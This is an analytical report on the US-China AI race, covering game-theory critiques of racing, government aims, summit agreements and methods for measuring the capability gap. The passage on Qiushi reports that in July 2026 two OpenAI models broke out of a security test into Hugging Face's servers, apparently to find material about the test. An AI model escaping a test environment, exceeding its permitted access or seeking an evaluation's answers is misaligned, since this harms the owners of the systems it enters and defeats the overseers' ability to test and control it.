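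Aschenbrenner answers that the leading state can use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this depends on the government wanting to do so, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for the problem. A change of president could remove that objection but would leave their other one, that a monopoly on superintelligence could also help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

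### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond to proposals for a new Manhattan Project with a more formal argument. They take the main assumptions of people who want to race as given and try to show, in seven steps, that those assumptions make racing a mistake.

1. The first country with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power.
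2. Governments know this, act rationally and put their own survival first.
3. A country whose rival is close to superintelligence therefore faces a threat to its existence, and has reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
4. An advantage this large requires extremely fast progress, because rivals could match or interrupt gradual progress. Fast progress leaves little time to learn how to control the system, and a system that can defeat any superpower's armed forces is also a threat to the country that built it.
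5. Whoever does control the system, perhaps one company or one government agency, gains the same advantage over everyone else in the country. Winning could therefore destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.
6. To win, a country has to avoid or survive the war, keep control of the system and preserve its own political institutions.
7. Given these dangers, each country would prefer that neither raced, and would race only if it expected the other to.

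Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid war at the third step. The rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing, and there would be no need to beat it. The leader might keep its project secret, but the project would need enormous data centres, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or the rival might not attack because it thought it could win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no spare time for safety. Better security doesn't help either, because a rival that can still steal the leader's work keeps up, and one that can't has more reason to attack.

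This step is less certain than it looks, because a rival can see a data centre without knowing how close the models inside are to superintelligence. If progress is as sudden as the fourth step requires, the rival may get no clear warning until it is too late to attack. A leader might then escape attack by luck, but relying on that would be a huge gamble for a government.

The seventh step matters most, because people often describe arms races as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*, in which holding back is best if the other side also holds back. The table shows one country's payoffs. It follows the definition in the paper's text, because the paper's own table swaps the 0 and the 2, which would make holding back the best choice in every case.

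| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is better when p is more than one ninth, so with these payoffs a country should hold back even if it thinks there is only a 12% chance that its rival will. This would support Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be far from perfect and still work.

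The result depends heavily on the payoffs. If falling behind a racing rival is worth −20 instead of 0, the required probability rises to about 72%. If racing alone is worth more than 10, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust is enough.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example that requires much more trust than their table does. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be at least 90% confident that China would also hold back. If the risk of war and of a coup at home brought the total danger of building to 30%, it would need only 70% confidence. The two countries therefore need less trust in each other when the race is more dangerous.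 But Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, so they cannot say how much trust would be enough.

Katzke and Futerman's argument also assumes that there is a single, decisive prize, which Kahl and Wang deny. The two positions are inconsistent, but each is a problem for advocates of racing. If superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, racing for it is extremely dangerous, and if it doesn't, coming first matters much less. The best reply is that a lead would bring a large but not decisive advantage, for instance in cyber operations. Such a lead could be worth having without giving a rival reason to risk nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman leave room for this reply, since they distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological advantage.

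### How talk of a race helps to create one

Some critics go further and argue that the race exists partly because people say it does. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a 2026 book chapter, University of Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how three ideas caught on among American policymakers after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would dominate for good. These ideas became the basis for a strategy of slowing China down by restricting its access to chips.

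The two countries' behaviour is better evidence of whether they are in a race than the origin of the idea is. Rendall and colleagues note that neither has imposed secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which would be odd if it were in a race for survival, although it tightened some of them again in November 2026.

In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) describe how talk of an AI race can reinforce itself. They studied reactions to DeepSeek's R1 model in the months after its January 2025 release, using American government texts, articles from the Chinese state outlet Xinhuanet, and discussions on Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. DeepSeek had trained the model on H800 chips, which Nvidia had made less powerful so that it could sell them in China.

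Each group drew a different lesson from those chips. American officials thought China was getting around their controls on the chip supply, and a congressional committee asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet viewed the controls as a failed blockade. Reddit users mostly discussed Nvidia's share price, after the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Engineers on Zhihu cheered for DeepSeek but noted that it still depended on Nvidia's CUDA software.

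Liu and Widder argue that claims about a race are used to justify spending and restrictions, and that the results are then treated as proof of the race. American controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip, the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to build a strong model, R1, and American officials took this as a reason for more controls. R1 also seemed to need far less computing power than its American rivals, which might have been a reason to build fewer data centres, but American officials concluded that the country had to build them faster.

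If DeepSeek had failed, officials could have said that the controls were working and should continue. If either result can be used to support the policy, neither result tests it. The policy could still be right, because a good Chinese model trained on weaker chips is also consistent with controls that slowed China without stopping it. The study also covers reactions to only one company's model, and people who discuss AI on Reddit or Zhihu may not represent the wider public.

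Liu and Widder conclude that commentators do more than describe the race. This is a fair account of how the race grew, but it may no longer help anyone leave it. Once both governments have built data centres and written export rules with each other in mind, the competition is real, however it began.

### The case for competing anyway

The strongest reply to all these critics is that even if China is not trying to reach superintelligence first, and the evidence on this is mixed, it could decide to. A government can change its aims in a week, but the chips, power plants and trained researchers for a serious attempt take years to assemble. If the United States held back because of China's present aims, it would be betting that it could notice a change and respond in time. Rendall and colleagues accept that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. If that has already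 happened, Washington can't reverse it just by changing its rhetoric.

China also might not match American restraint. Kahl told Chivvis that the race was "baked in" to the competition between states and companies, and that neither country was likely to slow down. The Biden administration repeatedly tried to discuss AI risks with China, but in Kahl's account Beijing first asked for concessions, such as an end to export controls or an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The two countries took years to agree, in November 2024, that humans and not AI should decide on nuclear launches. Trump and Xi have since begun a dialogue on AI, but in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, published in June 2026, the historian Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an arms control agreement. He described two races, one between companies and one between superpowers, limited only by money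 and physical resources.

Kahl adds that inspectors can count bombers on a runway but not a technology that is in everything. Katzke and Futerman agree that this rules out a treaty on AI in general. Arms control works best when inspectors can tell a weapon from a civilian product, and when inspections don't expose a country's other secrets. They argue that a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy.

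The idea that inspections could enforce a treaty against building superintelligence was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. The companies closest to automating AI research use the same models and data centres to serve customers, so an inspector might struggle to tell a superintelligence project from work on the next version of ChatGPT. Better algorithms could also make control harder, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge. If the computation needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years. A treaty based on the size of data centres would have to lower its limits every year, and it might only delay superintelligence.

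The last part of the reply is that a contest can be real without a finish line. No event ended the competition over undersea telegraph cables, but Germany still suffered for being behind in 1914. A state can also win even if there is more than one race. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, says there are two races but calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. Kahl would agree that there is a lot to lose, and he and Mitre wrote their list partly to tell the American government how to do better in each race.

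This reply works well against the view that a race without a finish line isn't worth entering. It is weaker against Katzke and Futerman, who want both countries to hold back, but only from superintelligence. To refute them, an advocate of racing would have to show that mutual restraint is impossible or that racing is much safer than they think. The Biden-era talks show that agreement is difficult, but they eventually produced one on nuclear launches.

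### What the critics want instead of victory

Kahl told Chivvis that policymakers in Washington agree on competing with China but not on what outcome to seek. Some hawks, including Matt Pottinger, who served in Trump's first administration, want to contain China and wait for its government to collapse, as the Soviet Union did. Kahl considers this infeasible and probably reckless because he expects China to last. For him, success means that the United States stays secure, prosperous and in control of its own future, while China remains a strong rival with advantages of its own.

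Kahl would combine this rivalry with cooperation on a few shared dangers. Neither government wants terrorists to use AI to make a pathogen, and the Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons to dislike an AI that nobody controls. As precedents, Kahl cites American and Soviet cooperation against smallpox and on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. He and Mitre suggest starting by exchanging information about AI accidents and safety practices.

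Katzke and Futerman propose a lasting agreement that neither country will build superintelligence. Each would monitor the other's largest data centres, with help from auditors and whistleblowers, and both could still compete in medicine, robotics and other uses of AI. They don't think the agreement would need a threat of airstrikes, because each country would know that cheating would restart the race. That deterrent is plausible for two careful governments, but it gives little protection against one that is desperate or badly informed.

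Rendall and colleagues are less confident in restrictions, because they expect superintelligence eventually to become possible on ordinary hardware. They want whoever builds it first to know how to control it. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country could share its safety research in the same way without waiting for a treaty, because it gains nothing if its rival loses control. But some safety research would also help the rival compete, because an AI that reliably does what its operators intend is a better product and a better weapon.

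These end states also differ in how easily a government could tell whether it had reached them. Inspectors could report, at least for some years, that neither country was training a model above an agreed size. Kahl's goal has no such test. If the United States led the world in AI services but bought its robots from China, people could easily disagree about whether it controlled its own destiny.

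## What the American and Chinese governments are trying to achieve

The common claim that America is racing to AGI while China spreads applications fits the leading American companies fairly well, but the American government much less well. Chan made a careful version of this argument for Brookings, and Rapley (2026) made another in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*. OpenAI and several of its rivals openly want to build AGI, but their ambitions don't establish what the government is trying to achieve. Official announcements aren't enough to establish it either, because governments sometimes announce aims that they don't fund.

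### The Manhattan Project that Congress did not fund

The clearest proposal for the American government to race to AGI came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in November 2024. Its top recommendation to Congress was a programme like the Manhattan Project. The commission described AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to what most people mean by superintelligence. It proposed multiyear government contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies rather than a government laboratory. The Pentagon would also give AI projects its highest priority rating, so suppliers would have to fill their orders first.

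Congress has not created the programme. A year later Trump compared a different project, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project. TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative* describes it as a national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The Energy Department is supposed to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers to government datasets, train scientific models on them and have AI agents test ideas in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The mission might speed up AI too, because semiconductors are another of its fields. But it would succeed by producing better reactors and materials, whether or not anyone reached AGI.

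### What the White House asks for

In January 2025, Trump signed an order making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). The order also called for an action plan, which followed in July.

The plan sets no target for AGI. It identifies the main obstacle to benefiting from AI as slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, and not necessarily a lack of good models. It proposes schemes in which companies could try out AI tools under relaxed rules, and regular comparisons of how widely American and rival armed forces use AI. It also calls for exporting the whole AI stack to any country willing to join an American alliance. Carrying out these parts of the plan would mean pursuing wide use at home and market share abroad, the aims commonly attributed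 to China.

The plan does help the companies at the frontier, mainly by speeding up permits for data centres and removing regulation. In a December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump wrote that to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Federal Register, 2025). In May 2026 he called off the signing of another order because he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). In the revised version he issued in June, he took credit for encouraging innovation and speeding up adoption across government and industry (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

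Some of Trump's officials have been dismissive of AGI. In August 2025 Krishnan, the adviser who named market share as the metric, called the idea that AGI was imminent a harmful distraction. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write that Trump's team is more sceptical of AGI than Biden's was and more interested in protecting the position of American technology abroad. Biden's administration reportedly built its chip controls partly to secure a lead in AGI.

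A government can still help companies race to AGI without sharing their goal. The big American technology companies spend far more on AI than Washington does. Even Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that Trump announced at the White House in January 2025, relies on private investors. If an American company reaches AGI first, it will probably do so with private money and for its own reasons, while the government removes obstacles.

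### Whether "super intelligence" is a new goal

The September 2026 order renaming AI seems to follow from views Trump already held rather than from a change of direction. He disliked the word "artificial" when he launched the action plan in July 2025, and proposed "genius intelligence" instead, according to TweakTown's *President Trump wants to rename 'Artificial Intelligence' to something else*. In September 2026 he let his social media followers choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. As Stanciuc reports, 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super", and the order cites no other consultation. The White House said in a fact sheet that it changed the name because the old one implies the tools merely copy human thinking.

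The order's scope also suggests that the government has not decided to build superintelligence in the technical sense. The order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. Building superintelligence would have required a change in what the government funds, and the order made none. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group gives AI more attention from senior officials, but it is not a research programme.

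Some members of Congress want to ban something they call by nearly the same name. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first half of that definition resembles many people's definition of AGI. Anyone who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill has not become law, but it shows how much depends on the legal definition that Trump's science adviser had until 28 November to draft. If Congress tied "super intelligence" to a level of capability, a promise to win the race for it would be much more specific than it is now.

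On the day Trump signed the order, he and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) also signed a voluntary safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A company first monitors its models during training and use for behavior such as helping with biological weapons or trying to hack outside systems. A separate internal team then checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. Finally, a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

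Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The signatories agreed on how to supervise powerful models but not on how powerful the models should become or how soon, so a company could comply fully while pursuing superintelligence as fast as it liked.

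### What Beijing has written down

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued China's best-known AI plan in July 2017, five years before the main American chip controls. The planners wanted both wide use of AI and the best science. China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and by 2030 lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications and become its main centre of AI innovation. The core AI industry was to exceed a trillion yuan by 2030.

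The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses on the use of AI in research, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices, AI agents and other applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It wants AI to have reshaped the economy and society as a whole by 2035. The policy also supports basic research on models, but it sets no target for AGI.

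The percentages are inexact because the policy does not define what they measure. They could be shares of people, households, firms or devices, and owning something might count as much as using it. The listed devices include phones, computers, cars, household appliances and wearables with AI. Suppose 700,000 people in a city of a million buy a new phone with an AI assistant. If ownership counts, the city has reached 70%, even if no factory or hospital there has changed how it works. The same city might be at 10% if the measure counts only firms whose AI agents do regular work. Ding would care about the 10% figure, but a local official under pressure to report success might prefer the 70%.

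The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues this policy. In its recommendations for the plan, the Communist Party's leadership called for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. Chan notes that the plan's target industries also include "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines.

Beijing may still be interested in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators render the phrase as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", and the second could mean little more than models like the one behind ChatGPT. A state-backed research institute in Beijing also has the phrase in its name. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reply that China's leaders have never made AGI a national priority, that most of their influential advisers doubt today's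 methods will be enough to reach it, and that nobody has found signs of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

Their best evidence is that no such project is visible, because a serious attempt at AGI would need enormous numbers of chips. The state has put more money into making those chips than into AI developers. The third phase of the national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan, nearly six times as much as the 60-billion-yuan AI fund that state-backed investors created in January 2025. But this spending doesn't show which goal China has, because a country would start by securing a supply of chips whether it wanted AGI in ten years or AI in every factory.

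### Chinese companies that want AGI

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI, and that the embargo on advanced chips was a problem for it but money never had been. In February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective. That September he told a conference that AGI was certain to arrive but was only a beginning, and that the final goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass humans.

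Wu has a commercial reason to talk this way, because Alibaba sells the computing power such a project would need. Many American executives have similar incentives, though, so anyone who takes their ambitions seriously should take Wu's seriously too. Chan treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that talks less about AGI than its American counterpart, but such exceptions are becoming more common. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist described self-improving AI as "a very plain idea".

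The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Official media have made a similar distinction. *Why the World Is Watching Superintelligent AI* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a January dialogue in the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, begins by contrasting people's enthusiasm for AGI with the way they talk about superintelligence. Someone who expects AGI to be a very capable assistant can want it badly without thinking that a lead of a few months would be decisive. Wu's remarks do not fit this pattern, and neither do plans for models that train themselves, since these could lead to an intelligence explosion even if their developers did not expect one.

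### The warning in Qiushi

On 16 November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's main journal of theory, published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026). The article warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

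The warning is one sentence in a long essay that is mostly about fake videos, attacks on power grids, the gap between rich and poor countries, and the slow pace of international rule-making. Qing Yuan also criticises countries that impose export controls unilaterally, and never proposes slowing AI down. jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take the key phrase more loosely, to mean a "burst" of intelligence. The essay also may not represent government policy. But the sentence was not an oversight, because the editors kept it word for word eleven days later in a shorter version for the journal's website, Qiushi's *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

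The journal's website had also prepared its readers for the idea. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to find material about the test. Zhong (2026), in *Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?*, compared the models to a student who leaves an exam to search the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong accepted that loss of control was a real risk but blamed America's reliance on the market. Zhong opposed any refusal to develop AI and argued for governing it while continuing to build and use it.

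A government that took the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously would have reasons to seek a joint limit, to race and to sabotage its rival, so we could not infer what Beijing wants from its belief in one. The essay shows that people close to the party's leadership can now discuss the danger in public. It would be better evidence of policy if Beijing then restricted Chinese companies that try to automate AI research.

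### A preference for use or a shortage of chips

The first of two explanations for China's emphasis on applications is that its leaders really do care most about productivity and industry. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see AI as part of a longer effort to move the economy away from cheap exports. This preference is older than the chip shortage. The 2017 plan already promoted AI in industry, and the name "AI Plus" echoes the 2015 "Internet Plus" policy, which encouraged traditional industries to go online.

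The second explanation is that China emphasises applications because it can't get enough chips to compete at the frontier. The 2017 planners wanted China to lead in theory and technology as well as applications, and Liang's remarks show that at least one developer would do more with more chips. Chan thinks both explanations are partly right. If the second is the main one, China's priorities could change quickly once Huawei's factories catch up.

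Washington offered China a better chip, the H200, and Beijing limited imports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had placed few orders as China built up its own suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Beijing's choice suggests that it expects a long contest in which independence from American suppliers is worth a delay, since a government that expected AGI to decide the competition within two years would probably have bought every chip it could. The choice does not show that Beijing would favor applications over AGI in the long run.

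More telling evidence would come from what China does as the shortage eases.

| What to watch | If China prefers wide use | If scarce chips are the reason |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Most run existing models for firms and public services | A growing share goes into developing stronger models |
| State funding | Spread across many firms and tied to customers | Concentrated on one or two very large projects |
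| Researchers | Free to change employers and publish | Moved into a national project under secrecy rules |
| Official targets | Use, output and productivity | Capability, such as automating AI research |

The share of its chips that China uses to develop models is better evidence of its priorities than the number. Suppose China has a million advanced chips and uses 300,000 of them to develop models, and its supply then grows to three million. If developers now use 900,000, they have three times as much computing power, but the share is still 30%, so China's priorities haven't changed. If they use two million, the shortage was probably holding them back. Analysts would also have to separate state-funded computing centres from private ones, or they might mistake Alibaba's priorities for Beijing's.

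On present evidence, the Chinese government's interest in wide use of AI looks settled, because it predates the chip shortage and Beijing has kept to it when better chips were available. Chinese companies' restraint looks more like an adaptation to the shortage. The two countries therefore differ less than the common account suggests. Both governments want wide use, strong domestic suppliers and good models, and some companies in both countries want AGI. But American companies have far more chips to pursue AGI with, and the Chinese government has far more power to redirect its companies.

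### Two summits and an undefined word

Before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, neither government wanted to slow AI development. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested that the two leaders could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. But according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), Trump wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering". On the day of the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", The News International reported in *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026).

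The two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. For example, it is unclear whether Washington would have to notify Beijing if an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) found no major breakthroughs but reported that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

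The White House also announced that both countries would call AI "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry was less enthusiastic, saying that it "respects" the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

The missing definition mattered more in November, when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that "SI" should not act autonomously in major military actions. This applies to targeting software that armed forces already use if "SI" means AI in general, but to nothing that any army has today if it means AI far more capable than humans. "Major" also needs a definition, since a drone that picks its own target might not count. Under either reading of "SI", the understanding goes beyond the two countries' 2024 agreement on nuclear launches.

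Trump said on the same trip that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", and remarked of superintelligence that "it may be too super". The second remark makes sense only if "superintelligence" has its older, stricter meaning, so Trump was using the word in both senses. jacquesthibs notes that China's own short record of the meeting adds little detail. Bessent also insisted that American companies had to stay ahead, because he regarded their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two governments had agreed on something neither should do while competing, but not on what they were competing for.

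### Europe's aim of technological sovereignty

The European Union's leaders define success as technological sovereignty, by which they usually mean that Europe can choose, run and keep the technology it depends on without a foreign government or company being able to stop it. The European Commission has had a vice-president with "tech sovereignty" in the job title since 2024. Europe could achieve sovereignty without being ahead of anyone, even if America had the best models and China the most robots. It could also do so without preventing other countries from being sovereign, whereas one country's dominance would prevent another's.

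Success for Europe is still hard to define. The Chinese essay *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou, 2026) describes a €20 billion European fund for very large AI data centres and a willingness to use many suppliers' models, including open Chinese ones, to depend less on any single American company. A German manufacturer that runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own servers contributes to European sovereignty if sovereignty means being able to do without any one supplier. If it means using European technology, the manufacturer would have to choose a model from a company such as France's Mistral.

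The same question applies to the data centres, because Europe buys 60% of its AI chips from Nvidia, by Zhou's figure. Installed chips would keep running after a cut-off, but Europe would still need Nvidia to replace them when they wore out. A practical test would be to ask which hospitals, banks and ministries could keep working for a year if their main AI supplier cut them off. Europe can also deter a cut-off by being able to retaliate, for example by withholding ASML's chipmaking machines.

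## How far apart the best models and their computing power are

Amodei wants American companies to slow down by no more than their lead over China, which would require knowing how long that lead is. Most estimates from 2026 put it between two and eight months. These estimates describe a *capability gap*, the difference in ability between two competitors' best models. Analysts measure the gap in points on a test and then, if they can, convert the points into months of progress.

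### Tests and votes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and several American models on nine benchmarks. On problems from a high-school mathematics contest, V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite software tools in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44% (CAISI, 2026).

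The mathematics test could not separate the two models because both scored close to full marks. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a test is most sensitive to differences between models whose ability is near its difficulty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to become too easy within one to three years. Anyone tracking the gap for longer has to keep changing tests, and scores on different tests are not comparable.

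Votes avoid this problem, because people can always say which of two answers they prefer. Visitors to the website Arena see two anonymous answers to their question and choose the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual scale, a model with a 400-point lead wins ten times for every loss, and one with a 40-point lead wins about 56% of the time. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best American models at building the visible parts of websites and finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the broader text ranking.

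Voters can easily see whether a web page looks good, but few of them can tell whether a security patch works. Arena now has a second ranking, Agent Arena, based on whether users confirm that an agent finished the job, whether they complain or correct it, and how often its commands fail. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but 13th overall after more than 17,500 sessions, according to Wen Zhou's *Moonshot Opens the Weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), written for the Chinese site IT Home.

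### Merging many tests into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt to put old and new models on one scale. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, using a formula for the score a model should get on each:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer program chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results at once.

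The method works because many models have taken several of the same tests. If an old model took only an easy test and a new model took only a hard one, their scores can't be compared directly. But if a third model scored 90% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one, the gap shows how much harder the second test is. Epoch AI requires at least four results for each model. It calculates all the models' scores together, so new results can slightly change the scores of models that nobody has retested.

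Epoch set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. A ten-point gap is meant to represent the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

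The zero on Epoch's scale is arbitrary, so percentage differences between scores are meaningless. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, a difference of about 3%. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the two models would be 8% apart.

A single score also doesn't show what a model is good at. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four separate skills instead, and Epoch itself publishes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber operations. Two countries could have the same overall score even if one led in mathematics and the other in hacking. That difference would matter greatly to anyone who expects a brief lead to bring an advantage mainly through cyber operations.

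### From points to months

To convert a gap into months, divide the points by the number of points the frontier gains in a year and multiply by 12. Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. In November 2026, Epoch's newsletter reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, beating the previous record of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The five-point gap was worth

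12 × 5 / 14 ≈ 4.3 months.

This means the frontier would normally take about four months to rise that far, not that OpenAI needed four months to catch up. Barely a week after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

Kimi K3 had the highest score of any Chinese model in the data that Epoch used for its September analysis. When Moonshot released it on 16 July, the leader was Fable 5, 5.2 points ahead, which also comes to a little over four months. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three other ways to get from scores to time, and all of them work with Epoch's figures:

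| Method | Point of comparison for Kimi K3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| First frontier model with a higher score | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | 4.4 months |
| Last frontier model with a lower score | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | 5.3 months |
| Trend line through the frontier models | Reached Kimi K3's score around 10 February | 5.1 months |

These results are close together, but the scores are uncertain. Epoch's 90% range is 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3 and 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5. Depending on where the true scores fall within those ranges, the gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than nine months, although neither extreme is likely.

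Comparing Kimi K3 with Fable 5.2 instead would give a gap of nearly 17 points, or 14 months. But Kimi K3 came out in July and Fable 5.2 in November, and Moonshot released a stronger model in between.

A gap of the same number of points equals fewer months when the frontier moves faster. Before reasoning models, the highest score rose by 6 points a year, so a five-point gap would have equalled ten months. Between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, it rose by about 28 points a year, a rate at which five points would equal little more than two months. Two models are too few to establish a new trend, and a score of 174 is still just within the range Epoch's old trend allowed for. But if the acceleration continues, analysts could report that China is closing the gap in months while the gap in points stays the same.

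Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and eight points. At 14 points a year, however, gaining eight points would take nearly seven months. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the lag in months is measured back to the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open one. If that closed model scored much higher, the lag comes out shorter than the gap in points implies.

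### The latest estimates of the American lead

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI used a similar method with fewer benchmarks, two of them hidden from developers, and estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task where V4 Pro had an even chance.

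By July the gap was smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated this Chinese model, released in June, about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

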